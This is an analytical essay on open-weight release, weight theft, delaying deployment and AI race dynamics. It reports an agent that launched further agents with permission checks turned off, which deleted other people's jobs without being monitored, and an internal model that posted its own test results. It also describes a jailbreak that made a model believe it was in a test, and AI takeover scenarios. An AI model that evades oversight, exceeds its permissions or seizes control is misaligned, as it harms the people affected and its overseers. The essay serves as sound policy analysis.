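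If a safeguard survived fine-tuning, developers would have less to fear from publishing weights. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological text and roughly halved the data from several other biological collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without the same reduction, and found no clear effect on biological ability.

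Stricter filtering has worked better on small models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

That resistance is not as expensive to test as it sounds. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token:

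6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

One H100 chip could do this in less than a day for well under $100, and the attacker OpenAI imagined could afford much more computing. The protection depends much more on how hard the text is to collect than on the price of computing.

Other training methods are meant to prevent later fine-tuning from restoring the dangerous ability. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested two of these in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attacker's procedure could defeat them.

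Sometimes people can bypass a model's safeguards without changing its weights. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, another open model from Moonshot, to give instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin. Over a week, Mindgard interfered with the model's standing instructions and got it to respond as if it were in a safe test environment. Mindgard told Moonshot about the weakness but had not heard back. Moonshot could repair only the copies it hosted itself.

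### Hosted first, weights later

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service and look for faults before publishing the weights. Stability AI tried this with its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Even a company that plans to release its weights therefore has a reason to guard them until testing is finished.

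Moonshot planned a gap of similar length in July 2026, promising to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. CBS News later described K3 as an open-weight model, so Moonshot evidently released the weights. Moonshot is not known to have given safety as the reason for the gap. It may have wanted to sell access before other companies could host the model.

Meta released Muse Spark Open six months after the hosted Muse Spark. The open version's extra safety training probably explains only part of the gap, since Meta was also changing its release policy.

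### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison writes that Microsoft organised the letter and counts 235 signatories, including Amazon, the Linux Foundation and OpenAI, which joined after the letter was first published.

The signatories accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, though they did not ask developers to publish everything. They argued that more people can find and repair faults in an open model, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that they favoured cheap, specialised open models and would keep the most capable models for problems that required them. The letter came after reports that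 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which several of the signatories used.

Anthropic did not sign. Days later, Dario Amodei disputed the claim that publishing weights helps people build better safeguards. He thought it could just as easily hinder them, according to CBS News.

The companies' case is strongest in computer security, where defenders can use a model to find a flaw and then repair the software. Hugging Face had just relied on open models to investigate its own breach. The case is weaker in biology. The Center for AI Safety points out that a model might help scientists develop a vaccine after an attack, but that many people would die before it was ready.

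Both sides also had a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can host. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, since most of its revenue comes from closed models, but it had published the open-weight model gpt-oss and may have wanted to remain free to release others.

### Proposals for tiered release

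In the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* (2025), Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel proposed a middle course in which developers would open a model only as far as they could show that it was safe. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers could support a release with a "safety case", a set of precise claims about the model and the evidence for them.

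*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended a neutral "staged release board" to choose which outsiders examine a model before its public release. Those outsiders would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported results that embarrassed the developer.

A tiered system is most vulnerable to leaks at any tier where selected outsiders receive the weights. LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 both leaked this way. Giving outsiders hosted access instead would avoid the problem, but they could not study the model's internal workings as freely or find out how easily an attacker could retrain it.

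In August 2026, the White House's voluntary system for testing new models exempted open-weight ones, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, although their developers have the least chance to correct mistakes after release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, WIRED reported on 12 August that the government planned to include open models once they reached the frontier.

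### When would withholding weights matter?

Soon after the launch of Claude Opus 4, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over all possible outcomes, in most of which there would be no pandemic.

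He started from COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people, and guessed that open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%:

30 million deaths × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stressed that the estimate was very uncertain because it depended on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

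He still thought publishing these weights would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use them to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would learn what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. He did not campaign for such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit.

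His conclusion depends on whether safety researchers use large open models. One commenter replied that they had barely used DeepSeek's biggest models and mostly worked with versions of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If most researchers do the same, developers could publish small models, withhold the largest and keep most of the benefit to research.

Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about 1.5 times, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He also thought the case against publication would be much clearer once models could accelerate research on new biological weapons. On this view, most of the argument for withholding weights concerns models more capable than those of 2025.

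### What does one developer gain by waiting?

Open models are not far behind closed ones. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The Center for AI Safety reports that by 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025.

A developer's delay keeps an ability away from the public only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model:

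time gained = the developer's delay or the time until a rival's release, whichever is shorter

If the developer of the best closed model withheld its weights for a year, it would delay the open release of a comparable model by four to seven months, by the UK institute's estimate. Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models are already among the best open ones, might delay it by only weeks. The same problem arises when companies disagree about the danger. Anthropic tightened its protections for Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The Centre for Future Generations notes that by July, the May version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous.

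The claim that waiting achieves little is therefore broadly right for one developer acting alone, but it is a weaker argument against rules that bind everyone. How quickly rivals catch up depends partly on what the leading companies do, since rivals learn from their published methods and distil their hosted models. If all the leading open-weight developers waited three months to release a new capability, the public would get it about three months later. When a developer publishes because others soon will, it gives them the same excuse to publish.

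A delay of a few months can help if people use it to prepare. Software companies can repair many flaws in four months with the help of a hosted model, but a government is unlikely to set up effective screening of DNA orders in that time. Hardware requirements delay some users further. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips even at 4 bits per weight, so most amateurs would have to rent computers or wait for a smaller model.

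*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the US government measure the lag between closed and open models. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill in testing, the lag is roughly how long everyone else has to prepare before people can download a model with the same skill.

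## Does delaying public release protect the weights?

A developer that postpones a hosted launch can keep fewer copies of the weights in fewer places, which makes theft somewhat less likely. The copies its own staff use remain exposed, so the value of a delay depends mostly on what the company does while it waits. The company also has to weigh that value against what other people lose when they can't use the model or don't know it exists.

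### What a developer gains by waiting

A large hosted service usually needs other companies' data centres, and the weights are then no more secure than those companies are, as Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. A company that launches later can delay using the less secure providers.

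However, restricting a product does not always restrict the weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, but according to the commentary, its public product, Fable 5, has the same weights and broader classifiers. The restriction limits who can use the model without the broader classifiers, but it can't reduce the number of machines that hold the weights, because the machines serving Fable 5 hold them too.

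Even a limited external release has weak points that the developer doesn't control. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. That spring's press reports were probably about this incident. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights.

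A delay also gives engineers time to harden the systems. They could do much of this work after a launch, but it is easier beforehand, when they can change a server without interrupting paying customers.

Delaying release protects best against distillation, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Defences after launch are only partial. For Fable 5, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases many of the remarks Fable makes between tool uses. To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on transcripts from the service. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to bypass them.

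Anthropic acknowledged that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as it makes other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as distillation, harder. A rival that knows about a better model but can't buy access to it has more reason to try to steal the weights.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff use Model 2, the more capable one, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use it "heavily" and that Anthropic has no plans to release it.

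How far Model 2 is ahead of Mythos 5 depends on the measure. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to find the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The comparison with Mythos Preview overstates Model 2's lead, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of normal progress.

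Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risk of theft. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. None of these reasons concerns theft. Anthropic first tried Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls, but its weight security remained at ASL-3, and it says that no frontier developer can yet stop states that attack through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic lists ten controls on access to the weights but redacted its caveats about six, so outsiders can't judge how well the ten work together.

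Internal use can also open unmonitored routes to the weights. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs belonging to other people, apparently by mistake. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, and the company noticed only because the jobs were gone. The commentary does not identify the model or say that weights were on the cluster. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but some use of sensitive clusters remains unmonitored.

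Secrecy may have given Model 2 some protection, since a spy can't look for a model without knowing it exists, but it also kept the public uninformed. Anthropic's report covers events up to 15 July, so staff had been using Model 2 for at least a month before anyone outside could read about it. OpenAI took longer to disclose that an internal model had posted its own test results on GitHub. Transformer reports that it did so at least ten weeks after the incident, and two months after celebrating the same model's work in mathematics.

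The law does little to shorten such gaps. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. But Transformer notes that the state does not publish them, that one adviser reviews them all, and that companies can write largely what they want. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but companies opposed it.

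### A worked example

The effects of hardening and delay are easier to compare with numbers. All of the following are invented. Suppose that a model in internal use has a 1% risk of theft each month, and that a hosted public release adds 0.5 percentage points. Hardening takes two months and then halves both risks. Over 12 months:

chance of theft = 1 − exp(−sum of the monthly risks)

The exponential prevents double counting, because thieves who took the weights in March gain nothing by taking them again in June. The calculation leaves out the time training takes.

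| Plan | Sum of the monthly risks | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, never harden | 12 × 1.5% = 18% | 16.5% |
| Keep the model internal, never harden | 12 × 1% = 12% | 11.3% |
| Release now, harden meanwhile | 2 × 1.5% + 10 × 0.75% = 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Release after hardening | 2 × 1% + 10 × 0.75% = 9.5% | 9.1% |
| No training or use until hardening is done, then release | 10 × 0.75% = 7.5% | 7.2% |
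| Keep the model internal and harden | 2 × 1% + 10 × 0.5% = 7% | 6.8% |

Hardening a company's systems reduces the chance of theft from 16.5% to 10.0%, even if the company launches its model immediately. Delaying the launch until the hardening is finished lowers the chance by only about one more percentage point. A company that never releases its model and never hardens its systems has an 11.3% chance of theft, slightly higher than that of a company that launches immediately and hardens.

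Waiting to train lowers the chance of theft further, to 7.2%, but partly because the model exists for only ten of the 12 months. Over the model's first 12 months, the chance would be 8.6%, about half a percentage point lower than if the company had trained first and launched after hardening.

### Which assumptions would reverse the result?

Hardening matters more than the release date in this example because it halves the risk for ten months, while the delay removes a smaller risk for two months. Hardening might achieve much less against a very capable state. If it reduced the monthly risks by less than about 7%, a two-month delay would protect the weights better.

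Delay also compares better when hardening is slow. If hardening took eight months, a company that launched at once and hardened would have a 13.9% chance of theft over the year, while one that waited eight months to launch and did no hardening would have a 13.1% chance. The two risks are equal when hardening takes a little over seven months, and RAND expected some of the work for SL5 to take years.

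The best practical argument for waiting may be that a launch could take engineers away from security. If hardening took six months because they were busy serving customers, launching at once would give a 12.6% chance of theft, compared with 9.1% for hardening first. Most of the protection would still come from the hardening, but the release date would determine when the company finished it.

The result for a model that is never released is more sensitive to the assumed numbers. If public release added more than about 0.7 percentage points of risk a month instead of 0.5, keeping an unhardened model internal would be safer than releasing and hardening it. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty about the real risk. But if rivals tried harder to steal a model because they couldn't buy access to it, its internal risk might rise from 1% to 1.5% a month, and delaying release would then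 have no benefit.

### "Beware delaying public deployment"

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal deployment. The main worry is that an AI system, or a few people who control one, could seize power. Theft of weights is a smaller part of the argument.

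The author describes a cycle in which a company internally uses an AI system that can do AI research on its own to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor to the public. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does so at that point. Otherwise, the company uses it internally and the cycle repeats.

A safety check just before release comes too late if an earlier system has already shaped its successor's goals. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a superintelligence that does not share its makers' aims. By December, the leaders of the company and the government are deferring to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, so a check then would come years too late.

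Delaying release also has drawbacks. The longer the public waits for models that a company already uses, the less chance society has to understand the technology before it advances again. Meanwhile, the company's leaders have abilities that nobody else has, and outsiders lack the best tools for safety research, for finding out what is true and for coordinating with one another. The author thinks access for selected partners provides only a small part of the benefits of public release, because most people never see what the models can do.

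The author doubts that a company could keep a dangerous system private forever. The system might appear safe when it was not, or outwit the people trying to contain it. Competition would also make it hard to withhold something so useful. Even if none of this happened, the system could copy itself to outside computers, or someone could steal its weights and release it. The possibility of theft therefore weakens the case for relying on a check at release, since a thief would skip it.

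In a footnote, the author goes further than the main text and recommends that models nearly able to automate AI research be released publicly before the company uses them for its own research. This would remove the company's secret head start but put the weights on customer-facing servers sooner. With the invented numbers above, launching two months earlier adds about one percentage point to the chance of theft. The author also accepts that a model too dangerous to use at all may be too dangerous to train, because of the risk of exfiltration.

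### Misuse and help for rivals

The author concedes that delaying the release of a model that could contribute to a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect is less clear over about one to five years, because releasing models step by step shows people the risks and gives more defenders access. In the long run, the author expects delay to do more harm than good. A company might limit misuse best by always releasing only models well behind the frontier, so that defenders kept a large advantage. But this would be expensive and require great discipline, and society could be unprepared for a sudden release after a long delay.

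Developers can also give defenders access before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release as a three-player game in which an AI company decides how much access defenders and attackers will have, and they then respond. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines the same problem for open weights, where the benefit of giving defenders a head start depends on whether attackers can get something equivalent elsewhere. Stolen weights are the best possible equivalent, and someone who steals a model that its developer is withholding from nearly everyone gets it before most defenders do. A head start for defenders therefore depends on keeping the weights secure throughout.

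The AI Futures author thinks the largest drawback of early release is plausibly that it helps rivals. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own research or train their own models on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and reduces the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, but estimates neither. The post also says little about the revenue from a launch. If that revenue pays for the computing power to train the next model, early release may speed up the internal development that the author wants to slow.

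Two short replies under the post focus on internal use. One reads the post as implying that companies should delay development and internal deployment, as its subtitle already suggests. The other guesses that a takeover from inside the company is a much greater danger than one after release. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group itself called for a far longer delay to development, which would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research.

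The argument is more convincing about where to put safety checks than about when to launch. A company can check a model before using it internally and still delay public release while improving its misuse classifiers. But the author is right that a launch delay alone doesn't change the most important use of Model 2, which is Anthropic's own. The author also concedes that delaying release may be a useful first step towards delaying the earlier stages, and Anthropic did go on to postpone training and limit internal deployment that autumn.

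### Does fear of theft speed developers up or slow them down?

Unless theft is very likely, a company has little reason to launch a model early just to earn money before it loses its secret lead. If the risk of theft were 1% a month, it would take almost six years for the chance of theft to reach one half. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival would normally catch up through its own research long before then. Theft would threaten the lead as quickly only if the monthly risk were about 20%. A hosted launch would also let rivals start distilling the model, which might shorten the lead.

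Fear of theft could instead make a company slow down, because a stolen model strengthens its rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft or sabotage could prevent a leading country or company from gaining a decisive advantage, which "modestly" lowers the expected benefit of racing. It acknowledges that AI might also help developers secure their systems, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

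The trade-off can be written as:

expected gain = (1 − p) × V − p × H

Here p is the chance of theft, V is the value of the lead if the company keeps it, and H is the harm if a rival gets the model. If the company considers H five times as large as V, training the model is barely worthwhile at the 16.5% chance of theft from the worked example. At 9.1%, after the company improves its security, the expected gain is almost half of V. Better security therefore removes one of the company's reasons for restraint, although it also makes going slowly safer, since a thief is less likely to take the results.

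The harm from theft also depends on how much computing power the rival has to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing power used to answer requests grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training and would still have to pay to run the model, which would be most of the total cost. The cost of training a model of given ability also falls about fourfold a year, so the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4 would fall to about $5 million in two years. Training has not levelled off, so stolen weights still save a rival a great deal. Even so, a rival with few chips could not use a stolen model on the scale its developer does.

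*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which people acted out AI races, and stealing weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all of them. Players often stole in secret, and a victim might learn only near the end that poor security could make all its earlier successes worthless. The games are better evidence of what people are likely to try than of their chance of success, because a game's organisers can let a theft succeed. But they do illustrate how a company can keep racing for a lead it has already lost to theft.

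Formal models suggest that open sharing and secret theft have opposite effects on a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that faster research brings each company a larger prize but exposes all of them to the same catastrophe. In his illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, while under a common rule they would take 69 months. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Leaks that reached everyone immediately might have a similar effect. But a spy usually passes secrets to only one rival, so that rival can still get ahead, and the victim may not know it has any reason to slow down.

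*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how a gap between internal and public models can encourage a race. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If this risk is low enough, they race, and if it is high enough, they can't keep racing in equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

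In the simplest version, where the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety, two evenly matched companies do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if:

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × growth rate of profits when both race

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed. If profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race, and safety research moves at half that top speed, the companies do better by holding back when the yearly risk is above 5%. But each company must also trust the other not to rush ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that this trust is harder to sustain when new abilities stay hidden until deployment, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

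In their model, hidden abilities bring neither profit nor danger until the company deploys them. Model 2 contradicts this, since it was already doing research. Their model also leaves out theft. Still, the suspicion it describes was visible in August, when OpenAI was holding Astra back and Anthropic's staff were using Model 2. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic did not pause internally, it would most likely reach human-level AI first. Anthropic could have addressed that fear by letting outside evaluators confirm how capable Model 2 was and how staff used it, without giving anyone the weights.
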